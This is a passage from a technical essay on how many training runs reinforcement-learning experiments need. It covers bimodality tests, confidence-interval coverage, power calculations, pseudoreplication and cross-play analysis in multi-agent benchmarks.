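*Coopetition-Gym v1* describes the test as usable with at least ten runs and comfortable with at least sixteen, but these minimums are too low unless the groups are of similar size. Di Martino and colleagues calibrated their own version only for samples of 20 or more because results were less stable with smaller samples.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the different verdicts for the three algorithms. If the returns form two compact clusters, a dip of 0.142 or 0.139 requires at least five of the 16 runs in the smaller one. M3DDPG's dip of 0.088 is close to 0.094, the most that three runs can give, and three runs are too few for significance. The three algorithms may behave alike, with two fewer M3DDPG runs landing in the smaller cluster by chance. A p-value of 0.349 is compatible with either one peak or two, so the test doesn't justify the label "high-variance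 unimodal".

The withdrawn claim about the joint venture is better supported, because thirty runs would probably have revealed an even or 70–30 split. Two or three of those runs could still have had a separate outcome.

### Could pooling have produced the two peaks?

The 16 runs per algorithm are pooled from more than one version of the game to give more runs to test. In the private version, each agent's reward is its own payoff. In the cooperative version, every agent gets the average payoff, and in the integrated version, each agent's reward also includes a weighted share of its partners' payoffs. The paper gives no breakdown, but seven original runs plus three new seeds in each of three versions would make 16.

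Pooling runs from different conditions can create two peaks even when each condition has only one. In ApacheProject, another game in the benchmark, MADDPG and MATD3 with private rewards reached a mean return of about 210,000 after 600,000 training steps and about 643,000 after a million. The successful million-step runs were all between 622,389 and 660,488. A histogram of both sets together would probably have two clear peaks, and a dip test would probably confirm them, but the cause would be the difference in training length.

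The reward versions could explain the clusters in PlatformEcosystem in the same way only if they produced very different returns. The bottom of the high cluster is more than twelve times the top of the low one, so if the integrated runs made up the high cluster and the other runs the low one, private returns would be at least 92% below integrated returns. Across the class of games that includes PlatformEcosystem, the median difference was 31%, and half of the combinations of algorithm and game had differences between 22% and 44%.

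That makes pooling unlikely as an explanation but still possible, because the largest difference anywhere in the benchmark was 97%. Changing the rewards can also change what the agents learn. In a bargaining game, the MASAC algorithm ended with negative returns in three of seven runs with private rewards, but earned about 24,000 with integrated rewards. A strip plot coloured by reward version would show whether both clusters appear within a single version.

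### Agents that are cheap to train many times

Researchers can do many more training runs when the agents are simple. The Stag Hunt experiment, for example, used 100 seeds per method. Economists use similarly simple agents to study pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning agents repeatedly set prices for competing firms. Basic Q-learning stores its estimates in a table instead of a neural network, so a training run needs little computing power.

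The agents "consistently" learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they had no way to communicate. They kept prices high by punishing deviations for a limited time and then gradually returning to cooperation. Calvano and colleagues found the same pattern when firms had different costs or faced different demand, when the number of firms changed, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

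This is strong evidence about the direction of the outcome, but not about the shape of the distribution. The threat of punishment can support a range of prices, so runs that all end above the competitive price could form one group, several groups or a wide, even spread. The average price would not distinguish between these cases. To see how much the runs differ, a reader needs the distribution of final prices, or at least some percentiles.

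Very large samples create the opposite problem for the dip test. Di Martino and colleagues compare two similar-looking distributions, each with a negligible second peak. The test did not reject the hypothesis of a single peak with 1,000 values, but it did with 100,000. They suggest averaging the test's results over many small random subsets. For a researcher with thousands of runs, the share of runs in the smaller group is more informative than a p-value.

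### What carries over from single agents

The causes of skewed and bimodal scores in single-agent learning are also present in multi-agent learning. Some runs never discover how to earn a reward, others learn late, and scores pile up at the limits of the scale. Averaging teammates' returns does little to make the scores more normal, because agents in the same run tend to succeed or fail together. Multi-agent researchers should therefore expect non-normal scores unless a plot suggests otherwise.

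The figure of about two thirds comes from two algorithms on simulated robots, so it is weak evidence of how often scores will be non-normal in a cooperative card game or a market. It also doesn't show how often runs reach different equilibria, since they can do so without the team's scores splitting into separate groups, as in the concert game. A histogram may have two peaks because some runs failed to learn rather than because runs reached different equilibria.

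The multi-agent studies don't show how often results are skewed or bimodal, partly because of how their cases were chosen. Kopparapu and colleagues looked for a game with varied strategies. *Coopetition-Gym v1* prescribes a dip test when a set of returns looks unusual, so the tested cases are not a random sample. The benchmark covers 311 workable combinations of learning algorithm and game. If the returns for every combination came from the single-peaked distribution most likely to give a false positive, about one combination would still reach a p-value of 0.0036 by chance. An experimenter who looked through all the results and tested the strangest ones could easily find it. The wide, empty gap between the clusters and the similar results for two related algorithms make chance a less likely explanation here, but the p-values alone overstate the evidence.

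Some results don't split into separate groups, but these attract less attention. All ten plain A3C runs of *Hidden Agenda* ended the same way, and the twenty runs of simulated electric fish fell into one band. None of the seven joint-venture settings tested in *Coopetition-Gym v1* showed significant evidence of a second peak.

Missing scores can bias the record in the other direction. On ApacheProject with private rewards, three of M3DDPG's 13 runs broke down numerically and produced no valid return. The other ten scored between 199,422 and 221,791. A plot of only those ten would show a single narrow group and omit the failures. The benchmark marks such failures separately in its rankings, and a plot should also give their number.

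To estimate fairly how often multi-agent results are skewed or bimodal, researchers would need a list of games fixed in advance, as Tanaka and Mahmood had for single agents, and would need to publish every distribution, whether or not it looks interesting. Thirty runs per game would be enough to find most 70–30 splits between well-separated groups, but far more would be needed when one outcome occurs in only one run in ten.

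## Whether intervals from three to ten runs can be trusted

A group that trains three teams instead of ten may not see any fail. If 30% of all possible runs fail, as in the ten-run example, the chance that n independent runs contain no failure is 0.7ⁿ, which is 34% for three runs, 17% for five and 3% for ten. Three successful runs might score 90, 92 and 94, which gives a t-interval of 87 to 97. The true mean is 67.4, almost 20 points below the lower end of that interval.

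Rarer failures are much easier to miss:

| True failure rate | No failure in 3 runs | In 5 runs | In 10 runs | In 20 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% | 9 |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 59 |

The same arithmetic applies to joint behaviours. If the 5–3–2 split in *Hidden Agenda* matched the true proportions, only 18% of three-run experiments would include all three outcomes.

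With a 30% failure rate, a t-interval misses the true mean mainly when the runs all succeed or all fail. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the mean in about 63% of three-run experiments, 83% of five-run experiments and 96% of ten-run experiments. The three-run intervals that do contain it are so wide that they are nearly useless, like the earlier one from −49 to 180.

### What a formula cannot add

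With three runs, the Student's t multiplier for a 95% interval is large, at 4.3, but it is correct only if scores are normally distributed. If every observed run succeeded, the multiplier can't account for a second group of failed runs whose scores are 80 points away.

Bootstrap intervals are even less reliable with three runs. Three scores give 27 equally likely ordered resamples, of which one repeats the lowest score three times and another repeats the highest. Each has probability 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the 95% percentile interval spans the lowest score to the highest. For any continuous symmetric distribution, that range contains the mean 75% of the time. If runs occasionally fail, it contains the mean less often.

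Could a cleverer method do better? Only by being much wider. Suppose ten runs all score 92 on the game scored from 0 to 100. A method that scores 0 in a quarter of its runs and 92 in the rest has a true mean of 69, and it would still produce such a sample 5.6% of the time. An interval that excluded 69 after ten scores of 92 would therefore fail too often for that method. By the same reasoning, here is how far down a 95% interval must reach, after nothing but scores of 92, if it is to work for every possible distribution on this scale:

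| Runs, all scoring 92 | Interval must reach down to |
|---|---|
| 3 | 34 |
| 5 | 51 |
| 10 | 68 |
| 30 | 83 |
| 100 | 89 |

Intervals with such a guarantee exist, and in practice they are wider still. One common version of the Bernstein interval needs only independent runs and known limits on the score:

```
M ± ( s × √(2L/n)  +  3R × L/n ),     L = ln(3/0.05) = 4.09
```

R is the range of possible scores, and s is the standard deviation calculated with divisor n. The second term allows for rare extreme scores that the sample may have missed. With ten runs on a 100-point scale, this term is 123 points even if all ten scores are identical. For a method that fails in 30% of runs, the Bernstein margin needs about 310 runs to shrink to 10 points, compared with 57 for the t-interval.

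### Ten good runs on PuddleWorld

Patterson and colleagues show all of this on real data. In the PuddleWorld experiment described earlier, where all ten runs happened to be good, they checked several intervals against the mean of 250 runs. Four intervals lay entirely above that mean. The Bernstein interval contained it, but covered most of the range of possible means. To detect a difference between deep Q-learning and another algorithm, they needed up to 1,000 runs with Bernstein intervals and only 30 with the percentile bootstrap.

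They report that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals on this task, and 30 for a good estimate of the mean. That seems optimistic. If 5% of runs fail, 36% of 20-run experiments and 21% of 30-run experiments will contain no failures. Real PuddleWorld scores have a long tail, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but the interval from a new 20-run experiment would probably be too narrow fairly often.

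### Comparing an algorithm with itself

A false positive is a reported difference between two methods whose true means are equal. The five-seed comparison from *How Many Random Seeds?* described earlier was a false positive. The difference was significant under both Welch's test and the bootstrap, even though both sets of runs came from the same program, which used DDPG, a standard single-agent algorithm, to train a simulated robot to run in the Half-Cheetah task.

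One such result proves little, since a test at the 5% level should give a false positive one time in twenty. To measure the actual rate, the experimenters took 42 runs of one version of DDPG and many times drew two random groups of equal size, from 2 to 21 runs each, and tested them against each other. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test gave a false positive about 10% of the time, and Welch's test slightly more than 5%. They advise against the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs per method and recommend Welch's test with a significance threshold below 5%.

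In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the same three researchers, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, compared six tests on simulated scores with one peak, two peaks or a long tail. They also used 192 real runs each of two single-agent algorithms, SAC and TD3. They raised the minimum for the bootstrap test to 50 runs. Welch's test was among the most robust, but its false-positive rate was about 10% when one method's scores had a long tail, regardless of the number of runs. When scores had two peaks, the false-positive rate was too high only with fewer than ten runs.

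A test that produces too many false positives will also detect more real differences, so the bootstrap's higher detection rate doesn't show that it is more sensitive than Welch's test. When the true difference was half a standard deviation and each method had three runs, the bootstrap detected the difference 23% of the time and Welch's test 5%.

Rank tests, which many textbooks recommend for non-normal scores, did badly when the two methods had differently shaped distributions. When one method's scores were skewed and the other's were symmetric, the false-positive rate of the Mann–Whitney test grew as runs were added. The test responds to any difference in how the scores rank, including one caused only by the shapes of the distributions.

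Testing an algorithm against itself is also a lenient check, because both groups have the same skew, which cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. Suppose instead that one method fails in 5% of runs, like the earlier one with a true mean of 87.9, and a rival with the same true mean scores within about a point of it in every run. In the 60% of ten-run comparisons where the first method never fails, it looks four points better, and the difference is significant under Welch's test.

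### Why pooling over tasks helps

Agarwal and colleagues checked the stratified bootstrap in a similar way. They trained the single-agent algorithm DER 200 times on each of 26 Atari games and treated the result from all 200 runs as the true value. They drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs and counted how often the 95% interval contained that value. Percentile intervals for the median and the IQM were accurate with about ten or more runs per game. With three runs, the intervals were too narrow, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that researchers might need to set a higher nominal level to get 95% coverage.

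Much of this pattern follows from a known flaw of the bootstrap. Resampling n runs understates the variance of their mean by a factor of (n − 1)/n. With many tasks, the errors in the separate estimates of spread average out, but this shortening remains. For a mean pooled over many tasks, it gives:

| Runs per task | Interval length, relative to the correct length | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
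|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 89% |
| 5 | 89% | 92% |
| 10 | 95% | 94% |

Pooling runs across games also makes an experiment less likely to miss failures entirely. If runs fail 5% of the time on every game, three runs on each of 26 games will include at least one failure in 98% of experiments. This helps only the pooled number, because an interval for any one game still depends on three runs. Agarwal and colleagues themselves call the bootstrap less useful for single tasks with few runs.

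The check covers one algorithm on one set of games, so it does not establish ten runs as a general minimum.

### A stricter test with eight algorithms

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reached a far more pessimistic conclusion. They ran each of eight single-agent algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic tasks. From these runs they drew 1,000 simulated experiments at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm on each task, and calculated percentile bootstrap intervals for each algorithm's average normalised score.

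When all tasks counted equally, the intervals failed too often with few runs. The paper gives the number of runs needed as 50 in one place and over 100 in another. Even at 100 runs, the intervals had an average width of 0.15, on a scale where most averages lie between 0 and 1. Another weighting, chosen so that no algorithm could win merely because the weights suited it, gave valid intervals with fewer runs, but mostly because the intervals were too wide to tell the algorithms apart. Jordan and colleagues conclude that finding the best algorithm reliably can take hundreds or thousands of runs for each pairing of algorithm and task.

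Their standard is stricter than the usual one because an experiment counted as a failure if even one of its eight intervals missed the true value. To compensate, they divided the 5% error rate by 112, the number of pairs, so each interval had a nominal level of 99.96%. Its ends then depended on the two or three most extreme of 10,000 resamples, where a bootstrap from few runs is least reliable. They also averaged all the scores, including the low ones that an IQM trims.

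### Why the advice differs

The recommended numbers look contradictory until one asks what each interval is for:

| Source | What the researchers estimated | Runs they considered enough |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | IQM or median over 26 games | About 10 per game |
| *How Many Random Seeds?* | Difference between two means on one task, by bootstrap | At least 20 |
| Patterson and colleagues | Mean on one task with rare failures | 20 to 30 |
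| Colas and colleagues | Difference between two means for several score shapes, by bootstrap | At least 50 |
| Jordan and colleagues | Means over 14 tasks for eight algorithms at once | 50 to over 100 |

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says bootstrap intervals are often more robust for skewed scores, especially for measures pooled over tasks. This advice is sound for ten runs on each of 26 games but poor for five runs on a single game.

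For a single task, three runs are too few for any interval to be both narrow and trustworthy. Five are little better unless earlier, larger experiments have shown that the scores form one compact group. With ten runs, the t-interval works reasonably well if failures are common enough to appear in the sample, or if they never happen. It fails for rates in between, around 5 or 10%, and ten scores are not enough to tell which case applies. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* reports 50 successes in 50 runs on one task, and even that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 7%.

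All this evidence comes from single-agent experiments, but there is no reason to expect multi-agent experiments to need fewer runs, since their agents can also settle into different equilibria from one run to the next.

### How quickly intervals narrow

*CRAX*, the safe-learning benchmark, trained eight single-agent algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. The interval's margin on each side of the mean averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. The paper describes further gains as small on most tasks and settles on ten seeds, where the margin ranged from about 5% on the easiest tasks to 30% on the hardest.

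If the standard deviation stays the same, the margin of a 95% t-interval shrinks from 9.0 standard deviations with two runs to 2.5 with three and 1.2 with five. Part of this early drop comes from the t multiplier, which falls as runs are added. Going from five runs to twenty still cuts the margin by more than half.

A narrow interval may still miss the true value, however. The *CRAX* paper warns that when the first three runs happen to agree, as they did on the tasks mentioned earlier, nothing in the interval itself reveals this problem. A rule such as "add seeds until the interval is narrow" would then stop too early.

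### How many runs a comparison needs

Even a valid interval may be too wide to answer the question. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. For two methods with n runs each, a good approximation is:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ_A² + σ_B²) / d²
```

Here d is the true difference between the two methods' means, and σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of their scores. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power.

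If two methods both have a standard deviation of 39.7, like the one in the ten-run example, and one is truly 20 points better, then n = 7.85 × (1,576 + 1,576) / 400, or about 62 runs per method. If the difference were 10 points, n would be four times as large.

Colas and colleagues simulated the power of Welch's test for normal scores. The columns give the true difference in standard deviations:

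| Runs per method | Half a standard deviation | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | over 99% |

A 20-point advantage in the example is about half a standard deviation, so a comparison with ten runs per method would detect it less than one time in five. Results were similar for scores with two peaks.

The formula needs standard deviations that nobody knows in advance. Researchers usually estimate them from a pilot experiment, but estimates from a small pilot can be far off. *How Many Random Seeds?* compares two versions of DDPG, for which a pilot with five runs each gave standard deviations of 1,341 and 990 and a performance difference of 1,382. The paper concludes that each version needs ten runs, but its figures match a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would need about 13. With ten runs of each version,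 the difference was significant, but the standard deviations were 1,086 and 1,454, so the version that had varied less in the pilot now varied more.

Small samples also tend to understate the standard deviation. In another example from the paper, an unlucky but realistic pilot of five runs leads to a plan for seven runs per method when 17 are needed. The error can be much larger when failures are rare. A five-run pilot of the method in the ten-run example has a 17% chance of containing no failure. Its standard deviation would then be about 2.6 instead of nearly 40, and the formula would recommend a single run. The paper advises at least 20 pilot runs and more runs in the main experiment than the formula prescribes. Setting d to the smallest difference that would matter in practice is also safer than using the difference seen in the pilot, which is as uncertain as the pilot's standard deviation.

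Making several comparisons further increases the number of runs needed. Testing a new method against five rivals on ten tasks involves 50 comparisons, and if none of the differences were real, two or three would still come out significant on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 50 comparisons, this replaces 1.96 in the formula with 3.29 and raises the number of runs from 62 to about 135.

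### What a run costs

Jordan and colleagues argue that researchers are unlikely to solve this problem by doing more runs. Influential papers have used one, three or five seeds, and reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computation. They estimate that rigorous benchmarking is practical only when a run takes minutes and thousands of processor cores are available.

Fast simulators have since made it practical to do many runs for some multi-agent games. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) runs both the game and the learning on a graphics processor, which can train many seeds side by side. On a simple game in which particles move around a flat world, it completed 1,024 training runs of QMIX in 198 seconds, while the older library PyMARL took 70 minutes for one. With that many runs, a failure rate of 5% would have a Wilson interval of roughly 4% to 7%, and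 the difficulties described above would largely disappear.

Most games are slower. The table uses their average training times to show what 50 runs would take one after another:

| Game and learning method | One run | Fifty runs |
|---|---|---|
| Particle world, PPO | 1.5 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| Overcooked, Q-learning | 10 minutes | 8 hours |
| SMAX, Q-learning | 60 minutes | 2 days |
| Hanabi, PPO | 450 minutes | 16 days |

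Training in parallel can shorten these times, but only as far as memory allows. Rutherford and colleagues used ten seeds per task in their comparison of algorithms, but left out Hanabi and the largest battles because Q-learning's store of past experience took up too much memory. SMAX is only an approximate remake of the StarCraft challenge, without the original game engine, so a precise result on one may not hold on the other.

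Agarwal and colleagues doubted in 2021 that more computing power would lead researchers to do more runs, because they keep moving to harder benchmarks. That still seems right for the most demanding games. But on the small games where many new multi-agent methods are first tested, researchers who do three or five runs could now often do more.

When each run still takes a lot of compute, Jordan and colleagues recommend weaker claims about rankings and more experiments on how an algorithm works. They surveyed 144 empirical papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference and found that 91% compared performance, but only 35% included an experiment on how an algorithm works. Some of these experiments need only one long run. A researcher can save the agent partway through training, change how it explores, train it briefly, and then return to the saved copy to try something else. With several agents, every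 copy starts from the joint behaviour reached in that run, so the researcher would have to repeat the experiment from other runs to learn whether the effect depends on that behaviour.

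## What counts as an independent observation

In any formula that divides by n, n must be the number of independent observations, but a multi-agent experiment has several counts that could be used as n. Ten training runs of a three-agent team, with 100 test episodes per run, give 30 agents and 1,000 episodes. In a two-player game, ten runs also allow 90 pairings of agents from different runs. In both cases, n is 10 for a claim about what happens when somebody trains the method again. Ten experiments that branch from one saved team count as one training run.

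### A hundred episodes of one team

Results vary on two levels: trained teams differ from one another, and each team's return differs from episode to episode. If n runs each play m test episodes, the variance of the overall mean is:

```
variance of the mean = B / n  +  W / (n × m)
```

B is the variance between the true averages of different runs, and W is the variance between episodes played by the same team. Extra episodes reduce only W's contribution to the variance of the overall average. With a single run, B's contribution stays at B however many episodes the team plays, and the experimenter needs at least two runs to estimate B.

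In the ten-run example, suppose that each team's episodes have a standard deviation of 10 points, so that W is 100. The variance of the ten scores is 1,574. Episode noise accounts for 1 of that (100/100), which leaves about 1,573 for B. The table shows four ways to spend 1,000 test episodes:

| Runs | Episodes per run | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 12.5 |
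| 100 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 |

A researcher who trained only one team would not notice the problem. An interval over 100 episodes has a margin of about 2 points, so a typical successful team would have an interval of 90 to 94, and a typical failed team 8 to 12. Each interval accurately describes the performance of the team that played, but neither is close to the expected score of 67.4. The same limitation applies to any interval computed over evaluation episodes, such as the per-task interval in Gorsane and colleagues' protocol.

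Pooling all 1,000 episodes of the ten teams as if they were independent gives a standard error of 1.2, about a tenth of the correct value. Averaging each team's episodes first and analysing the ten averages corrects this.

Pseudoreplication is the mistake of treating dependent observations as independent. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a study of scoring rules for classifiers, deliberately demonstrates it. Its 90 pairs of results include two readings of each trained run, and treating all 90 as independent overstates the effective sample size about tenfold. The difference between two settings then has a p-value of 0.017, but it is not significant when analyzed with the correct unit.

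### One trained policy per method

Some researchers train each method only once. *TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues, 2026) presents a new way to train cooperating agents and compares it with six older methods on nine tasks, including exploration and firefighting. Each method has one training run per task, always with seed 42. The trained policies then play the same 100 test episodes, in simulated worlds not used in training, and a paired test compares their returns world by world.

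One reason for this design is that it requires fewer training runs. The experiment already took 126, and ten seeds per method would have taken 1,260. Testing every policy in the same worlds also removes the differences in difficulty between worlds, which would otherwise hide small differences between policies. Someone choosing which of two trained teams to deploy needs this comparison.

A significance test on one training run of each method doesn't show which method would do better if both were trained again. Saleh Abadi and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their comparisons as "conditional on the shared draw" of the random seed. But they also use these tests to explain why their method works. On one firefighting task, switching off a component lowered the return from 290.1 to 272.6, a significant difference that they attribute to the component. On the larger exploration task, three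 of the four altered versions significantly beat the full method, the best of them by 9.10 to 6.91. Either result could be due to chance in a single training run.

QMIX's results on the firefighting tasks raise the same doubt. On two of the three tasks, its final policy never put out a fire and scored exactly −60, although its average return during training had been positive. With only one run per task, readers cannot tell whether QMIX usually fails this way.

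Such a test can find a significant difference between two runs of the same method. If a researcher trained the method in the ten-run example twice, one team would fail and the other succeed in 42% of cases (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). In those cases, the gap between the teams would be about 82 points, which would be highly significant in a test over 100 episodes.

### Why teammates are not separate observations

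If three agents share one reward, each run produces the same return three times. Treating the thirty returns from ten runs as independent would cut the standard error in the example from 12.5 to 7.0 without adding any information.

Agents with separate rewards also depend on each other, because each learned from data the others helped to produce. In many systems they share a network. All the agents in a *TANDEM* team use the same weights and differ only in what they observe and in an identifying label.

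Ignoring this dependence can also make the standard error too large. In the concert game, the two players' average return is the same in every run, so its standard error is zero, but treating the twenty returns from ten runs as independent would give 0.23. In either case, the solution is to reduce each run to one number, such as the team's total, the first player's return or the gap between the players, before calculating statistics across runs.

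### Playing with partners from other runs

Researchers usually score a team in self-play, where agents play with the partners they trained with. Cross-play combines agents from different runs to test whether those runs have learned compatible conventions.

A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives an example from the cooking game Overcooked, where an agent may learn to expect onions from its right and then not know how to react when a new partner brings them from the left. Other differences between teams are harmless, such as walking different routes through the kitchen when neither route gets in the other's way.

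High self-play scores that barely vary can hide a complete failure to coordinate with anyone else. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, show this with a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions:

| | Partner picks 1 | Partner picks 2 | Partner picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
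| **Agent picks 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent picks 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In self-play, the best teams always pick action 1 or always pick action 2. Every such run scores 2, so the standard deviation across runs is zero. But an agent from one kind of run scores −2 with a partner from the other, and if both kinds are equally common, the average cross-play score is 0. Any two agents that always pick action 3 would score 1 together.

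Neural networks give similar results in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and score at most 25. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 pairs of agents with each of four methods, using three seeds for each of four network designs. Their own method, Other-Play, randomly relabels the card colours for each player during training, so that agents can't rely on arbitrary colour codes.

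| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD, an existing method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods perform almost identically in self-play, and Hu and colleagues report a margin of error of only ±0.04 for SAD. In cross-play, SAD agents misread each other's hints. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

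The gap between self-play and cross-play scores can persist even with Other-Play. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents from ten runs scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play.

In larger teams, agents from two runs can be mixed in several ways. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) tried every split, from one agent of the first team up to all but one, and averaged the results. They trained teams with five standard algorithms on a pursuit game and several StarCraft battles. Overall, teams whose agents had trained together (matched seeds) earned higher returns than teams whose agents came from different runs of the same algorithm (mismatched seeds).

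This is good evidence that separate runs can learn incompatible conventions, but it doesn't show how often they do, because Wang and colleagues kept tasks on which the difference was significant and dropped at least four others. They chose tasks this way to get varied partners for a later experiment.

Even on the remaining tasks, teaming agents with unfamiliar partners from a different algorithm lowered scores by widely varying amounts. In the pursuit game, QMIX agents averaged 23.3 with their own partners and 2.7 with agents trained by MAPPO. In a battle of ten units against eleven, they averaged 19.9 with their own partners and 18.6 with MAPPO agents.

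### Ninety pairings from ten runs

Ten runs of a two-player game give 90 ordered pairings in which the two players come from different runs. Each run takes part in 18 of them, so if one run has learned an unusual convention, 18 scores fall together. The 90 scores therefore contain much less information than 90 independent scores would.

Huang (2026), in *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size*, analyses the same problem for leaderboards on which every entry is compared with every other. For M entries, or here M runs, the two approaches give roughly:

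```
pairings treated as independent:  variance ≈ v / (number of pairings)
shared runs taken into account:   variance ≈ 4c / M
```

v is the variance of the pairing scores, and c measures how much runs differ in their average compatibility with other runs. The number of pairings grows with the square of M, so the value of the first formula shrinks far too quickly as runs are added.

Huang calculated the effect of treating pairs that share units as independent, using a model that also fits conventions. Each unit has a 20% chance of being one type and an 80% chance of being the other, and a pair succeeds if the types match, which happens 68% of the time. With 40 units, a nominal 95% interval that treated the 780 pairs as independent contained the true success rate only 30.7% of the time. With 160 units, coverage fell to 15.7%. Three methods that allowed for shared units had coverage of 93% to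 94%. In the same model, an interval that treats the 90 ordered pairings of ten runs as independent has coverage of 30%.

In Hanabi, for example, the cross-play mean rose from 15.32 to 18.28 when Hu and colleagues removed the worst of the 12 models trained by SAD with Other-Play. That model took part in 22 of the 132 pairings and, judging from the two means, averaged about 0.5 points in them. The published margins of error, ±0.65 with the model and ±0.36 without it, are consistent with dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of pairings.

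A jackknife gives a very different answer. It leaves out each run in turn and calculates the standard error from how far the mean moves. Since leaving out the worst model moves the mean by 2.96 points, the jackknife standard error must be at least 2.96, more than four times the published figure. (The 12 models also differ in network design, so they are not exact repeats of one experiment.)

The naive interval is not always this bad. If actions 1 and 2 are equally common in Forkel and colleagues' game, every run is compatible with half of the others, so c is zero and sharing runs adds little. The naive calculation still counts each pair twice, once in each order, although both orders give the same score.

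### Resampling whole runs

A bootstrap can respect this structure if it draws runs instead of pairings. For ten runs:

1. Test every ordered pairing and put the scores in a ten-by-ten table, with rows for the run that supplies the first player and columns for the run that supplies the second.
2. Draw ten run numbers at random, with replacement.
3. Collect the scores for all pairings among the drawn runs. If a run was drawn twice, its pairings with the other runs count twice, but leave out its pairing with itself, which is a self-play score.
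4. Average the collected scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

Suppose eight of the ten runs learned one convention and two learned another, and a pairing succeeds only if the conventions match. Then 58 of the 90 pairings (64%) succeed. Treating the pairings as independent gives an interval of 55% to 74%, while resampling whole runs gives about 36% to 100%. The upper end is 100% because roughly one resample in nine contains no run from the smaller group.

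In Huang's model with ten runs, this bootstrap interval has about 87% coverage, which is far better than 30% but still short of 95%. It falls short mainly because all ten runs learn the same convention in 11% of experiments. In those experiments, every pairing succeeds, and resampling cannot reveal the missing convention.

The choice of unit can decide whether a result is significant. *The Convention Gap* (2026) estimates a small effect, −0.64 percentage points, from games between seven AI agents in 49 ordered pairings. The effect's confidence interval excludes zero when the analysis resamples moves, games or pairings, but includes zero when it resamples agents. The paper adds that seven agents are too few for a reliable interval, which is a reason to make a weaker claim rather than to return to resampling pairings.

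Another approach is to use each run only once. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested Other-Play on Yokai, a cooperative memory game, in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They trained eight seeds for each version of their code and used each seed in one pairing per version, because the usual practice of pairing every seed with every other violates the independence that confidence intervals require. Within one version, eight seeds give four separate pairs.

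Wolski and colleagues offer a second, less convincing argument. In one version, three of the eight seeds were noticeably weak, and they worry that these would enter a disproportionate number of pairings if every seed played every other. The weak seeds would enter 36 of the 56 ordered pairings, or 64%, but the expected share is the same if the eight seeds are split into pairs at random. Both approaches estimate the same average, and using all the pairings estimates it at least as precisely. The advantage of separate pairs is a simple, valid standard error. Testing pairings usually takes much less compute than training, so it makes sense to test them all and resample whole runs.

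### Training both methods on the same seeds

Dependence between runs can also help. If a researcher trains two methods on the same seeds, as Shcherbinin and colleagues did in the Stag Hunt, a seed that is lucky for one method may be lucky for the other, and subtracting the two scores removes the shared luck. For n seeds, the variance of the mean difference is:

```
( σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀ ) / n
```

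Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores, and ρ is the correlation between their scores on the same seed. With separate seeds, ρ is zero and the last term disappears. If the two standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ), which is 0.71 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.32 for ρ = 0.9.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, used a simulated economy with 100 households and a government that learns to set taxes. Sharma trained the system with and without a universal basic income on the same 22 seeds, for 44 runs in total. Each run counts as one observation, even though it contains 100 households.

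When the government aimed for both high output and low inequality, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039 on average. Ignoring the pairing gives a 95% interval of −0.097 to 0.018 for the change, which includes zero. The paired interval is −0.052 to −0.027. Both intervals use the same 44 runs and differ only in the analysis. Pairing narrows the interval because the correlation between paired runs was high, at 0.963. Without pairing, Sharma would have needed roughly 900 runs to get an interval this narrow.

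The gain from pairing depends on the outcome and the objective. When the government aimed only for output, the correlation for wealth inequality was 0.681. Pairing narrowed the interval by 42%, but the interval still included zero.

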